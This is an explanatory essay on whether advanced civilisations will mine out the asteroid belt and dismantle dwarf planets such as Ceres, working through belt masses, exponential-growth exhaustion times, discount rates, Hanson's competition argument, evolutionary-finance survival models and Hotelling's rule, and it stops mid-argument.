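# Will advanced civilisations strip asteroids and dwarf planets, and can the prediction be tested?

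## What is predicted, and how strong is the claim?

Some futurists, economists and astronomers expect that, over thousands or millions of years, humans or their machines will mine out most of the asteroids and take dwarf planets apart for their material. Several extend the forecast to any technological civilisation elsewhere that has such bodies within reach. The work would begin as asteroid mining, which removes a small part of a body, and grow into stripping, which removes most of the usable material from a body or a whole belt of bodies. Neither has happened yet, though spacecraft have brought back research samples from a few asteroids.

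### The bodies and their masses

Asteroids are rocky remnants of the Solar System's formation about 4.6 billion years ago. Most orbit the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, in the main belt, which contains between 1.1 and 1.9 million asteroids wider than a kilometre and millions of smaller ones, according to NASA's *Asteroid Facts*. Mining plans usually start with near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Composition also matters for mining, and it varies. The most common asteroids (C-type) are dark and probably consist of clay and silicate rock, the "stony" ones (S-type) combine silicates with nickel-iron, and a third class (M-type) is metallic.

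NASA's *The Kuiper Belt* describes the belt as a doughnut-shaped region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Its main part ends about 50 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and NASA cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of objects there at least 100 kilometres wide.

A dwarf planet is a body that orbits the Sun and is round under its own gravity but has not cleared its orbit of other objects. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopted the category in 2006 and moved Pluto into it. Royal Museums Greenwich's *What is a dwarf planet?* lists the five that the IAU recognises: Pluto, Ceres, Eris, Haumea and Makemake. More than a hundred others may be undiscovered. Ceres is the only one of the five in the main asteroid belt. According to NASA's *Ceres Facts*, astronomers called it an asteroid for most of the time since Giuseppe Piazzi found it in 1801. Its mass is still counted as part of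 the belt's.

Astronomers estimate the belts' masses from their gravitational pull on other bodies. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, fitted the mass of each belt to more than 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft. The figures for Mercury and for Ceres, which the Dawn probe orbited, come from a compilation by Menichella (2026), *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*. The figure for Pluto comes from Princeton University's *Sol Planetary System Data*.

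| Body or belt | Mass (kg) | Earth = 1 | Main belt = 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.00016 | 0.39 | Menichella |
| Main belt, with Ceres | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.00040 | 1 | Pitjeva and Pitjev |
| Pluto | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.0022 | 5.5 | Princeton University |
| Kuiper belt, with Pluto | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.020 | 49 | Pitjeva and Pitjev |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 0.055 | 138 | Menichella |

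The Kuiper belt row is the least certain in the table. *The hot main Kuiper belt size distribution from OSSOS* (2023) uses a telescope survey to estimate 0.014 Earth masses for the main classical part of the belt, with an error of up to a factor of three because the density and reflectivity of the objects are poorly known. A 2020 gravitational fit by Di Ruscio and colleagues gave 0.061 Earth masses for the whole belt. *Evolution of INPOP planetary ephemerides and Bepi-Colombo simulations* (2021) replaced that model's circular rings with the elongated orbits of real objects, which reduced the estimated mass by about half. These estimates do not all cover the same region. Although the spread is important to planetary scientists, it makes little difference to a forecast that covers thousands of years.

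The uneven distribution of mass does matter. Pluto has more than five times the mass of the entire main asteroid belt. Within the belt, Ceres has 39% of the mass, and Menichella puts the four largest bodies (Ceres, Vesta, Pallas and Hygiea) at 62% combined. A civilisation that spared those four could use at most 38% of the belt's mass, and one that wanted more than 61% would have to mine Ceres, which is a dwarf planet.

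### What the material would be for

If asteroid mining reached the scale of stripping, most of the material would stay in space, unlike the precious metals for sale on Earth that popular accounts focus on. Writers on the subject discuss four main uses for this material.

One use for mined material is building habitats, large rotating structures whose spin presses the inhabitants against the inner surface in place of gravity. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), Elvis, an astronomer, and Milligan, a philosopher, suppose that much of what miners extract would end up in habitats. It would then be hard to recover, because people would object to having their homes recycled, especially when those homes supply their air. Elvis and Milligan also think that only a vast number of habitats would approach the limits of the asteroid belt's iron supply.

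Solar collectors could use far more material. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of collectors around a star, numerous enough to catch a large share of its light. One published design takes the material from Mercury. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the disassembly of Mercury unlikely and models asteroids as a source instead. The amount of material needed depends on how thin the collectors can be. Elvis and Milligan calculate that an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron, with the four largest asteroids left alone, would make two million rings of girders the size of Earth's orbit, but they doubt this would be enough for a solid sphere.

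The most speculative use is building computers. A civilisation that prizes computation, perhaps because its members are themselves software, might turn rock into processors and the equipment that powers and cools them. The same priority could also keep a civilisation at home. In an archived mailing-list post, *Re: ASTROENGINEERING: When Stars go Dark*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined descendants who care above all about fast computation that only works locally and so leave distant matter untouched. He thought it unlikely that every society would end up that way.

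Propellant is the most ordinary of the four and probably the earliest. Many asteroids contain water, which can be split into hydrogen and oxygen for rockets to burn. Ceres may be 25% ice by mass, according to Davis (2023), writing for the Planetary Society. Unlike the other three, propellant cannot be recycled, as Elvis and Milligan point out, so busy traffic between the planets would need fresh material for as long as it ran.

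### Three events and three strengths of claim

The phrase "mining the asteroids" covers activities of very different sizes. In the smallest, someone extracts material from an asteroid and sells it at a profit. In the next, an economy uses up most of the main belt. In the largest, a civilisation dismantles a dwarf planet by lifting all of it, layer by layer, against its gravity.

If a company made money in 2040 by selling water from a small near-Earth asteroid, that would settle the question of commercial mining. It would remove only one obstacle to dismantling Ceres, since a civilisation that cannot mine a small asteroid will not dismantle a large one. At the rate of all iron-ore mining on Earth, which Elvis and Milligan put at 2.2 billion tonnes for 2016, removing Ceres would take about 430 million years. Only growth sustained for centuries would shorten that to a time a forecaster could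 defend. One profitable water business is not evidence that growth will last that long, that anyone will want a billion billion tonnes of rock and ice, or that nobody will stop them.

The claim varies in strength as well as in what it predicts. The weakest version is that stripping is possible, because known physics permits it and the energy and time exist. A stronger version is that stripping is probable if civilisation survives. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back to the Solar System*, an essay written for the research group Arb Research, reports a similar view about a still larger undertaking. It says some futurists think it likely that humans or their successors will try to settle the galaxy, absent an existential catastrophe in the next few centuries. The overall chance of stripping is the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of stripping given survival, so stripping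 can be probable if civilisation survives but less likely than not overall. For example, if those two chances were 50% and 90% (figures chosen only for illustration), the overall chance would be 45%.

Inevitability is a much stronger claim still. It requires the chance of foreclosure to be zero, or close to it, foreclosure meaning an event such as extinction or a permanent ban after which stripping can never happen. Hardly anyone defends this version explicitly, though summaries come close to it. Long Now Boston, reporting a talk by Elvis, describes the asteroid belt as "fully mined" within a millennium, but includes the condition "under exponential growth" in the same sentence. Elvis himself presumably doesn't believe the outcome is fixed, because he and Milligan propose that humanity leave seven-eighths of the Solar System's exploitable material alone, which would be pointless if nobody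 could stop. Hanson (2008) states his own condition openly in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, where he holds that one can see a million years ahead only by assuming that our descendants will have long since run into hard limits.

The prediction that some civilisation somewhere will strip its asteroids is a much weaker claim than the prediction that humans will. Nobody knows how many civilisations there are, but if there were a thousand, each with an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of doing it, at least one almost certainly would, even though any given one, including ours, almost certainly would not.

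### Where the idea comes from

The idea is nearly a century old, and its best-known sources claimed less, or something different, than later retellings suggest. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal described permanent space habitats, hollow globes some ten miles across, built mostly from small asteroids, Saturn's rings or other debris. Freeman Dyson went much further in a short article in *Science* in 1960. He considered a civilisation that takes apart a planet of Jupiter's mass to surround its star with a shell of inhabited material. He forecast that population pressure would drive an industrial species to something of the kind within a few thousand years, "barring accidents", so his forecast depends on the species surviving. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, returned to a smaller scale in *The Colonization of Space* (1974), which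 proposed rotating cylinders built first from lunar material and later from asteroids. A 1975 NASA summer study in which he took part estimated that the main belt could supply habitats with the living area of 3,000 Earths. In *Mining the Sky* (1997), John Lewis, a planetary scientist at the University of Arizona, valued the metals of a single two-kilometre asteroid at about $20 trillion, at prices that would collapse if anyone delivered so much metal at once. He thought the belt could support several tens of quadrillion people. The figures from the summer study and from Lewis are capacities, so they support a claim of the "possible" kind but leave open whether anyone will build the habitats.

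### The terms and the arguments

Three ideas from economics recur in the debate. A planning horizon is how far ahead an actor considers consequences when making choices. A firm that ignores everything after its next ten years has a horizon of ten years. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an actor marks down a future benefit against a present one. At 3% a year, a million dollars due in a century counts for about $52,000 today, which is why few investors care about projects that pay off in 2126. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth. Elvis and Milligan give 35 years for growth of 2%, 20 years for 3.5% and a little over 7 for 10%. Growth and discounting both compound, so over long periods they make a future economy look enormous and a future payoff look nearly worthless.

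Proponents of the forecast rely on four arguments. The argument from growth is that an economy expanding by a few per cent a year will exhaust any fixed stock of material, including the asteroid belt, much sooner than intuition suggests. The argument from patience is that actors with long planning horizons and low discount rates will take on projects whose returns take centuries, and that such actors will gain influence over time. The argument from competition, which Hanson develops for colonists "hindered only by nature and each other", is that whoever leaves material unused loses it to a rival. The argument from machines relies on self-replicating machinery, which builds copies of itself from local material and energy. In a speculative piece in *Communications of the ACM*, such machinery mines planets around other stars, to the great profit of "the investor who is patient".

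Critics object that a forecast without a deadline cannot be proved wrong, because its defenders can answer any record of high costs and meagre results by saying that it is still too early.

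## How long would a growing economy take to use up the asteroid belt?

The argument from growth is the easiest of the four to turn into a date. In Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis recalls hoping that the asteroid belt's iron would last about 10,000 years. But he and Milligan calculated that a space economy growing at 3.5% a year would use an eighth of the iron in about 400 years and the rest in another 60.

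### Elvis and Milligan's calculation

Elvis and Milligan start from a belt mass of about 3 × 10¹⁸ tonnes. They assume that the belt has the same overall composition as Earth, about 30% iron, which gives roughly 10¹⁸ tonnes of iron. They compare this with Earth's iron reserves, the iron that miners could realistically extract, which the US Geological Survey put at 82 billion tonnes in January 2017. One-eighth of the belt's iron is about 1.5 million times that amount.

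The preprint of their paper mistakenly gives the belt's mass as half a percent of Earth's. Earth's mass is 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, so the belt's 3 × 10¹⁸ tonnes is only 0.05% of it. The error does not change the 400-year figure, because the rest of the iron calculation uses the tonnage, which is close to the 0.04% of Earth's mass that Pitjeva and Pitjev measured.

The growth rate comes from the history of iron and steel production. World output grew from about half a million tonnes of pig iron around 1800 to half a billion tonnes of steel in 1994. That thousandfold increase is ten doublings in roughly 200 years, or one every 20 years, which is 3.5% growth a year. Iron-ore mining grew at a similar pace between 1994 and 2016.

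A millionfold increase in yearly production takes 20 doublings, or 400 years at 20 years each. The ratio of an eighth of the belt's iron to yearly production would then be about the same as the ratio of Earth's reserves to mining today. Three more doublings take use from an eighth to a quarter, then a half, then everything. This method is rough because it compares a stock with a yearly rate, but adding up each year's extraction, starting from 2.2 billion tonnes, gives similar results of about 414 years for an eighth of the iron and 474 for all of it.

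People find the short gap between an eighth and the whole hardest to anticipate. The physicist Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, illustrated it with bacteria that double every minute. A single bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:57 it is still only one-eighth full. Humanity had used almost none of the Solar System's resources when Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of a spaceflight company, said that there "for all practical purposes, we have unlimited resources", as Scientific American reports. Elvis and Milligan propose stopping at an eighth because the three remaining doublings might leave just enough time to change course.

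Mining more distant material would not delay exhaustion for long. Elvis and Milligan suppose that the Kuiper belt has up to ten times the resources of the main belt, enough for a little over three doublings, or some 60 years. Their ratio is too low; Pitjeva and Pitjev's figures put it at almost 50, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 112 years. For the Oort cloud, a very distant and poorly known shell of comets, Elvis and Milligan assume one Earth mass of material and add another 80 years. They put its iron at 200 times the main belt's, but their own tonnages imply 2,000 times. At this growth rate, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only 66 years. Interstellar asteroids would add almost nothing, because only roughly one a year enters the Solar System, bringing about a million tonnes.

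### A formula for any growth rate

The same reasoning works for any stock and any growth rate. Let M be the mass available, R the mass that miners extract in the first year, and g the growth rate. After t years they extract R·e^(gt) a year, where e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718). The total extracted by year T is the area under that curve:

total = R(e^(gT) − 1)/g

Exhaustion comes when the total equals M. Solving for T gives

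**T = ln(1 + gM/R)/g**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bartlett applied this formula to coal and oil. A summary of his papers by APS, the American Physical Society, calls the result the "exponential expiration time".

For the asteroid belt, M is 2.4 × 10²¹ kg. Total mass is steadier than reserves, which change with prices and exploration. Tuck (2026) reports in *Iron Ore*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, that Earth's iron reserves are 87 billion tonnes, more than in 2017 despite the mining since then. This estimate assumes that R is 2.5 × 10¹² kg (2.5 billion tonnes), close to the 2.6 billion tonnes of iron ore that Tuck reports was produced worldwide in 2025.

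At the starting rate of use, the belt would last M/R, or 960 million years. At 3.5% growth, gM/R is 33.6 million, and dividing its natural logarithm, 17.3, by 0.035 gives 495 years. This is slightly longer than the 474 years above, mainly because the formula includes all of the belt's material, while Elvis and Milligan count only its iron.

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Years to use one-eighth of the main belt | Years to use all of it | Years to use the Kuiper belt as well |
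|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 163 | 184 | 223 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 436 | 495 | 607 |
| 2% | 35 | 735 | 840 | 1,035 |
| 1% | 70 | 1,400 | 1,610 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 11,700 | 13,800 | 17,700 |
| 0% | none | 120 million | 960 million | 49 billion |

From the same starting rate, removing the dwarf planet Ceres would take about 375 million years without growth, but about 470 years with growth of 3.5% a year.

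The starting rate, R, is an assumption. Nobody mines asteroids today, and the 495 years begin only when extraction in space matches that of the iron-ore industry on Earth. At 3.5% growth, the belt would last about 690 years if R were a thousand times smaller (2.5 million tonnes a year), and about 1,110 years if R were one tonne a year. A bad guess about R can therefore change the estimate by centuries, which would matter a lot to an investor but very little in a forecast over a million years.

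### What the formula proves

The mathematics is sound, but it proves only that steady growth in the extraction of fresh material, however slow, eventually exhausts the supply. Even growth of 0.1% a year, too slow to notice in a lifetime, empties the belt in less than 14,000 years.

The answer depends almost entirely on whether extraction keeps growing for that long. A tenfold change in M or R shifts the date by decades or centuries, whereas a change from slow growth to none moves it from thousands of years away to nearly a billion. If extraction declines, the belt may never run out. For example, if extraction began at 2.5 billion tonnes a year and then fell by 1% annually, the total ever mined would equal 100 years' supply at the starting rate, or about a ten-millionth of the belt.

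Long extrapolations have a poor record. Scientific American cites an 1894 forecast that horse manure would bury London's streets nine feet deep within about five decades, which the car made irrelevant. Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer who has worked on protecting other worlds, welcomed Elvis and Milligan's general stance but told the magazine that nobody is in a position to make such specific claims about resources so far ahead. His criticism applies more to the 400-year estimate than to the argument behind it. Replacing one metal with another would not spare the belt, because M includes every material in the belt, but a substitute from the Moon or Mercury might.

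### Does the use of material keep growing?

Material extraction on Earth has grown for as long as good records exist. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* counts all the biomass, fossil fuels, metals and other minerals that people extract. The total rose from 30.9 billion tonnes in 1970 to an estimated 106.6 billion in 2024, an average increase of 2.3% a year. At that rate, the belt would last about 735 years from the same starting point.

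Total extraction grew by 2.1% a year from 1970 to 2000, by 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2012, while Asia built cities and roads, and by only 1% a year from 2012 to 2020. UNEP estimates growth since then at 2.9% a year, partly from modelled data. Growth in iron output has slowed more clearly. Elvis and Milligan cite 2.2 billion tonnes for 2016 and Tuck gives 2.6 billion for 2025, which implies growth of about 1.9% a year, and world output did not rise between 2024 and 2025. If present policies continue, UNEP expects total extraction to rise from about 100 billion tonnes in 2020 to 160 billion in 2060. That is growth of 1.2% a year, a third of the rate used for the 400-year figure.

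The record supports continued growth over the next few decades, at less than 3.5%. We cannot tell from it what will happen over five centuries, and critics can point to several ways growth might stop.

Elvis and Milligan's growth rates are for newly extracted material, so more recycling would lower them. UNEP calculates that recycled material made up only 9% of the material the world economy used in 2019, and that the economy as now organised could reach 30% to 40%. Circle Economy's *Global Circularity Rate Fell to 6.9%* (2025) reports a lower share, down 2.2 percentage points since 2015, even though the amount of recycling had grown.

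Recycling a higher share of material would delay exhaustion but not prevent it. If recycling rose from 9% to 40% of all material and stayed there, fresh extraction would fall once by about a third, then resume growing at the old rate. At 3.5% growth, the belt would last 12 years longer. Recycling 99% would add about 130 years.

A growing economy also cannot meet all its needs from scrap, because the scrap comes from an earlier, smaller stock of goods. UNEP found that the world added a net 31 billion tonnes to its buildings, infrastructure and other durable goods in 2019. Much of the rest of the material it used went on food and fuel, which nobody can recover the way they can metal or concrete. A space economy would also lose some material permanently, above all propellant. Elvis and Milligan think near-complete recycling may arrive first in space habitats, which would have to manage without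 supplies from Earth for years at a time. But recycling can save most of the belt only if the total stock of goods in use stops growing.

People may each reach a point where they do not want more material. There is some evidence for this in rich countries, where the material footprint has stayed flat since the financial crisis of 2008–09, according to UNEP. The footprint includes the raw material behind imported goods, so moving factories abroad cannot explain the result.

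The world average, by contrast, rose from 8.4 tonnes per person in 1970 to 13.2 in 2024. People in rich countries still use six times as much as people in poor ones, so the average could keep rising as poor countries catch up. Down To Earth's *Sand demand surges fivefold in five decades* (2026), reporting on another UNEP study, says that the built-up area per person grew from 43 square metres in 1975 to 63 in 2025. But catching up would end eventually, and a sixfold increase is fewer than three of the roughly 25 doublings that the 495-year schedule requires.

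In the last year of that schedule, miners would extract 3.5% of the belt, or 8.4 × 10¹⁶ tonnes. For a population of ten billion, that is 8.4 million tonnes each. At today's rate of 13.2 tonnes per person, only a population of more than six quadrillion would use it all. Ordinary living standards will not produce such demand without an enormous increase in population. The demand would have to come from a project that itself needs vast amounts of matter, such as a swarm of solar collectors.

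Defenders of the growth argument can reply that use does not have to grow for ever, as long as it levels off high enough. If extraction grew at 3.5% a year for 200 years and then stayed constant, it would level off at about 1,100 times the starting rate, and the belt would last another 875,000 years. If it grew for 300 years, it would level off at 36,000 times the starting rate, and the belt would last another 26,000 years. This is a good reply for a forecast that covers a million years, but defenders who use it have to give up the claim that exhaustion is only centuries away.

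If world population goes into a long decline and each person's use of materials has levelled off, extraction will shrink too. This is the safest case for the belt, because even a slow decline would limit the total amount people ever extract. Population is still growing, but the rate fell from 1.9% a year in the 1970s to about 0.8% in 2020–24, according to UNEP. Down To Earth cites a projection of 9.6 billion people in 2050, up from 8.2 billion in 2025.

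The usual answer is that a minority can keep growing while the population as a whole shrinks. If 1% of people belonged to communities growing by 1% a year, and everyone else declined by 1% a year, the growing communities would become the majority after about 230 years, and total population would then start rising again. The arithmetic is right, but the scenario requires children to keep their parents' preference for large families through eight or nine generations, even though many of them could leave for the majority's way of life. Another answer is that demand need not come from people if self-copying machines create demand of their own.

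An economy can grow by making better things instead of more things. A new phone may weigh less than an old one and do far more. According to UNEP, world output grew a little over fivefold after inflation between 1970 and 2024, while material extraction grew about three and a half times, so each dollar of output now needs about a third less material. Economists call this relative decoupling. Sparing the belt would take absolute decoupling, in which output keeps growing while material use stops growing or falls. The world as a whole has not achieved this. Material efficiency began to improve around 2012 and has since levelled off. UNEP's more sustainable scenario cuts the projected growth in material use by about 30% by 2060, so material use still grows.

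Proponents of the growth argument question how long this could continue. If output grew by 3% a year for a thousand years on a fixed quantity of matter, each kilogram would have to provide about ten trillion times as much value as it does now. That is hard to believe, and a civilisation that wanted to keep growing would presumably look for more matter long before then. But if there is a limit to the value people can get from a kilogram, output must also stop growing once the accessible matter runs out, and it could stop earlier, with most of the belt still in place. Which happens first depends on whether fetching another tonne from the belt costs less than getting more value from a tonne already in use.

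## Why would longer planning horizons make extraction more likely?

Mining the asteroid belt means spending money long before earning it back. Whether that looks cheaper than making better use of the material at home depends partly on how heavily investors discount the future. The argument from patience is that people who discount the future less will fund slow projects and gain influence. These two claims need separate evidence, and even if both are right, a patient owner might still leave an asteroid where it is.

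### How long an investor will wait

Take a project that costs 1 unit of money now and pays 100 units once, after T years. At a discount rate r, that payoff is worth 100·e^(−rT) today. The project breaks even when this equals 1, which gives

**T = ln(100)/r**

The longest an investor will wait for a hundredfold return is about 4.6 years (the natural logarithm of 100) divided by the annual discount rate. That is 66 years at 7%, 154 years at 3% and 4,600 years at 0.1%.

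| Discount rate per year | Longest wait for 100 times the cost (years) | For a million times | For a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 66 | 197 | 296 |
| 3% | 154 | 461 | 691 |
| 1% | 461 | 1,380 | 2,070 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 13,800 | 20,700 |

The argument depends much more on patience than on how much the asteroids are worth, because a larger return adds surprisingly little to the time an investor will wait. An investor with an annual discount rate of 1% would wait longer for a hundredfold return than an investor with a rate of 7% would for a billionfold one.

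On the simplest fuel-saving route, cargo from Ceres would reach Earth's orbit in about 16 months, so shipping from the main belt does not require much patience. The same kind of route from Pluto takes about 45 years. At a 7% discount rate, cargo from Pluto would have to be worth 24 times what it cost to send, and at 3% about four times. The longer wait is for the industry itself to pay off. If investors had to support it for a century before it paid anything, they would need to get back 1,100 times their stake at 7%, 20 times at 3% and only 1.1 times at 0.1%.

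Once such an industry existed, ordinary firms could run it by selling each year's output, as mining companies do on Earth. The 495-year schedule for the main belt could therefore go ahead without anyone planning that far in advance. Long planning horizons matter most for starting the industry and for mining distant bodies such as Pluto.

### What very patient investors might fund

A probe sent to another star is a harder test than anything in the Solar System. Suppose the probe builds solar collectors when it arrives, copies itself, and sends home designs, research results and entertainment by radio. Suppose also that one year's harvest of energy, no larger than the sunlight reaching Earth's surface, is worth a million times the energy spent on the trip. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probe would reach the nearest star in about 42 years. Discounting at 7% would divide the payoff by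 19, but it would still be worth about 50,000 times the energy spent.

At a hundredth of the speed of light, the trip would take 420 years, and the investment would fail at a 7% discount rate but return about three times its cost at 3%. A full swarm of collectors around a star like the Sun would catch some two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth's surface, for billions of years, so a sufficiently patient investor could accept even slower trips. At a discount rate of 0.1%, a payoff keeps 61% of its value after 500 years and 37% after a thousand. At 3%, it keeps less than a millionth after 500 years. An investor willing to pay for a voyage to another star would readily pay for a 45-year haul from the Kuiper belt.

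These calculations count only energy. They leave out the cost of inventing the probe and the chance that it fails. They also assume that the investor, or the investor's heirs, will still own the proceeds.

Ownership is the weakest part of the case, because investors may not keep the returns. An investor who pays a wealth tax of 2% a year has to discount at 2% or more, however patient he is, and will wait no longer than 230 years for a hundredfold return. A 1% yearly chance that war or revolution wipes out the investment in effect adds one percentage point to the discount rate. A distant colony might also keep what it produces, or trade with everyone on equal terms. In that case, whoever paid for the colony would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with the rest of the world. A large government might accept that, but a private fund probably would not.

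The economist Martin Weitzman's work on uncertain discount rates weakens the point about expropriation. Imagine an investor who thinks the yearly risk of losing everything is permanent and equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. The correct way to value a payoff due in a thousand years is to average its value in the two cases. This gives 18% of the full amount, almost all of it from the low-risk case. Applying the average risk of about 1% would give only 0.003%. A modest hope of lasting stability is therefore enough to make some very slow projects worthwhile.

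Even patient investors would still prefer higher returns. If robots on Earth could double their owners' capital every year, money left at home would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years, and no rational investor would send it to the Kuiper belt until those opportunities ran out. The case for settling space in the near future is poor anyway, because robots that build solar panels, sealed life-support systems and small self-sufficient factories would all earn more on Earth at first. Bases in Antarctica or under the sea would also be cheaper refuges from a global catastrophe. The incentive to leave should grow as energy use on Earth approaches the limit set by sunlight, which could be centuries away.

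### Would competition favour long-range planners?

These are the choices very patient investors would make if they had the money, and Hanson's *Long Views Are Coming* argues that they eventually will have it. He treats history as a contest among organisms, genes and cultures for control of the distant future, which has so far produced mostly short-term behaviour. Predators evolved to plan part of a chase. Farmers learned to plan a year ahead, saving grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans lasting a few years but do badly with longer ones. Hanson argues that if competition continues for long enough, some actors will become able to plan over very long periods, and this will give them enough of an advantage to dominate.

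The argument holds only if actors differ in how far ahead they look and pass that difference on to their successors. Looking further ahead must also bring an advantage soon enough for selection to act on it, competition must last, and the long-range plans must work.

The second of these premises is the most doubtful. Selection favours what has already succeeded, so a plan that pays off only after a thousand years gives its owner no advantage before then. Meanwhile, a rival that puts all its resources into rapid expansion may take over the territory. Long-term planners can win only if they also do well along the way, for example by saving and steadily accumulating wealth. Hanson partly concedes this, noting that even machine-learning systems selected for the final result of a game mostly get there by reacting to the current position.

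He also admits that the plans are poor, partly because long-range forecasters have weak incentives. The people who run organisations also have short horizons themselves. He suggests freeing some organisations from close human control and selecting them for results over long periods, though he admits he is wary of creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people.

In a later post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson says he thinks a longer horizon leaves such actors less room for choice. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and food and spend the day making art, while someone who cares about the next ten years has to earn a living. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive this year but not the next few decades. A nation that wants to prosper for a century has to watch its birth rate, savings and debts, and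 compare them with those of its rivals. If Hanson is right, long-range planners with quite different aims would all have to keep up with their competitors, and extracting unused material from asteroids would be an obvious way to do it.

A reader's comment published with *Long Views Are Competitive* disputes that the competition is still going on. The reader argues that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have largely prevented wars of conquest since 1945, so badly run states now survive when stronger neighbours would once have absorbed them. This is a good objection to the claim that competition between states is currently selecting for anything. It is weaker against the long-run claim, because eight decades is a short time and firms, families and investment funds still compete. It is also unclear whether such an arrangement could last for thousands of years.

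### What models of markets show

Hanson points to evolutionary finance, the study of which investors gain wealth over time and which lose it, as a guide to what selection would produce. The theory supports him up to a point. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, model traders who bet on an endless series of random events. The traders differ in patience and in how accurately they judge the odds. Each has a survival index:

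**survival index = ln β − I**

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it is delayed by one period. I is the Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero for a perfect forecaster. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing. The traders' tastes and their aversion to risk don't affect who survives.

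Each trader in the paper's main example spends a fixed fraction of his wealth every period and invests the rest. Patient traders spend a smaller fraction, so their share of total wealth grows. Suppose two groups forecast equally well, but one discounts at 2% a year and the other at 3%. If the patient group starts with 1% of the wealth, it will own half after about 460 years. If it starts with a millionth, it will take about 1,400 years, which is still short compared with the periods that forecasts about asteroid stripping cover.

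However, poor forecasting can cancel the advantage of patience. Suppose two traders bet once a year on the toss of a fair coin. One believes that heads will come up 60% of the time, which gives him a forecast error of about 0.0204. If he discounts at 1%, his index is about −0.0304. The other discounts at 3% but knows that the coin is fair, so his index is −0.03 and he wins in the long run. A modest misjudgement has outweighed a two-point difference in discount rates. This is a problem for Hanson's argument because people generally forecast distant events less accurately, and the longest plans rely on those forecasts.

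*Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar theorem, which Yan proved in 2008, in which the index combines the discount rate with the squared forecast error. These results depend on strong assumptions. Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total wealth is limited and that markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event. They warn that their conclusions may fail if the economy grows too quickly. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy the survivor is the investor who is effectively less averse to risk, so patience is not the only trait that affects survival. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that selection for good forecasters can fail when markets are incomplete. Real markets are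 very incomplete over long periods; for example, nobody can buy a contract today that pays out in 2526 if Ceres has a working mine.

### Has selection made people more patient yet?

Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that people have become more patient over the centuries. Interest rates after inflation fell from 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today. They attribute this fall to patient people having more children, who inherit some of their parents' patience through genes or upbringing. Survey data from Germany support the first part of this explanation, since people who describe themselves as more patient have somewhat more children.

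To estimate the size of the effect, Stefanski and Trew built a model that starts in 1300 with 10,000 family lines, each with its own fixed discount rate. They chose the starting mix of rates so that the model would match the spread of patience found in experiments today. As selection raised average patience, the model's interest rate fell by nine percentage points, compared with almost eleven in the historical record. With only one family line, and therefore no selection, the rate fell by less than two points.

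Their formula for average patience gives a discount rate of about 6% in 2000, falling to about 4.5% in 3000 and 3.5% in 5000. The 2000 figure is high because they fitted the model to returns on shares. The average can never fall below about 2.2%, the rate of the most patient family line in the model. At that rate, nobody would wait more than about 210 years for a hundredfold return. So even on a favourable account, selection among people like those alive today produces planners who look about two centuries ahead, not the thousands of years that a rate of 0.1% would allow. Longer horizons would require new kinds of actor, such as people who live indefinitely or organisations designed to be patient.

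Other economists doubt that births had much to do with the fall in interest rates. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2021*, confirm the long decline but find no promising causal role for demographic or productivity factors. Their test might miss a gradual change in which families have the most children, so their finding does not refute the selection account, but it leaves that account resting mainly on a model. An NBER summary of their work, *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, gives the average fall as 0.016 percentage points a year and adds that the pattern does not appear in data for the last 150 years alone. Extending the trend would be a mistake, because a rate of 2% would reach zero in 125 years, and nobody supposes that people will then stop caring about when they are paid.

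The historical evidence is compatible with a slow increase in patience. It does not show that the actors who dominate the economy today plan centuries ahead, and Hanson himself says they don't.

### Why a patient owner might leave the material in place

If very patient actors eventually take charge, whether they strip the asteroids will depend on what they want, because a low discount rate gives more weight to every long-term aim, including keeping something intact. A patient person who values asteroids as wilderness, or as a record of the Solar System's formation, will care about preserving them further into the future. Hanson would reply that such people lose ground to rivals who use the material. But even an owner who cares only about profit may have a reason to wait.

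The American economist Harold Hotelling gave the standard analysis in 1931. The owner of a mine can dig up a tonne now, sell it and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If he expects the profit per tonne to rise faster than the interest rate, leaving it there is the better investment. If he expects it to rise more slowly, he should sell at once. With many owners making the same comparison, the profit per tonne should rise at exactly the interest rate, so that

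**p(t) = p(0)·e^(rt)**

where p is the price minus the cost of extraction and r is the interest rate. This is Hotelling's rule.

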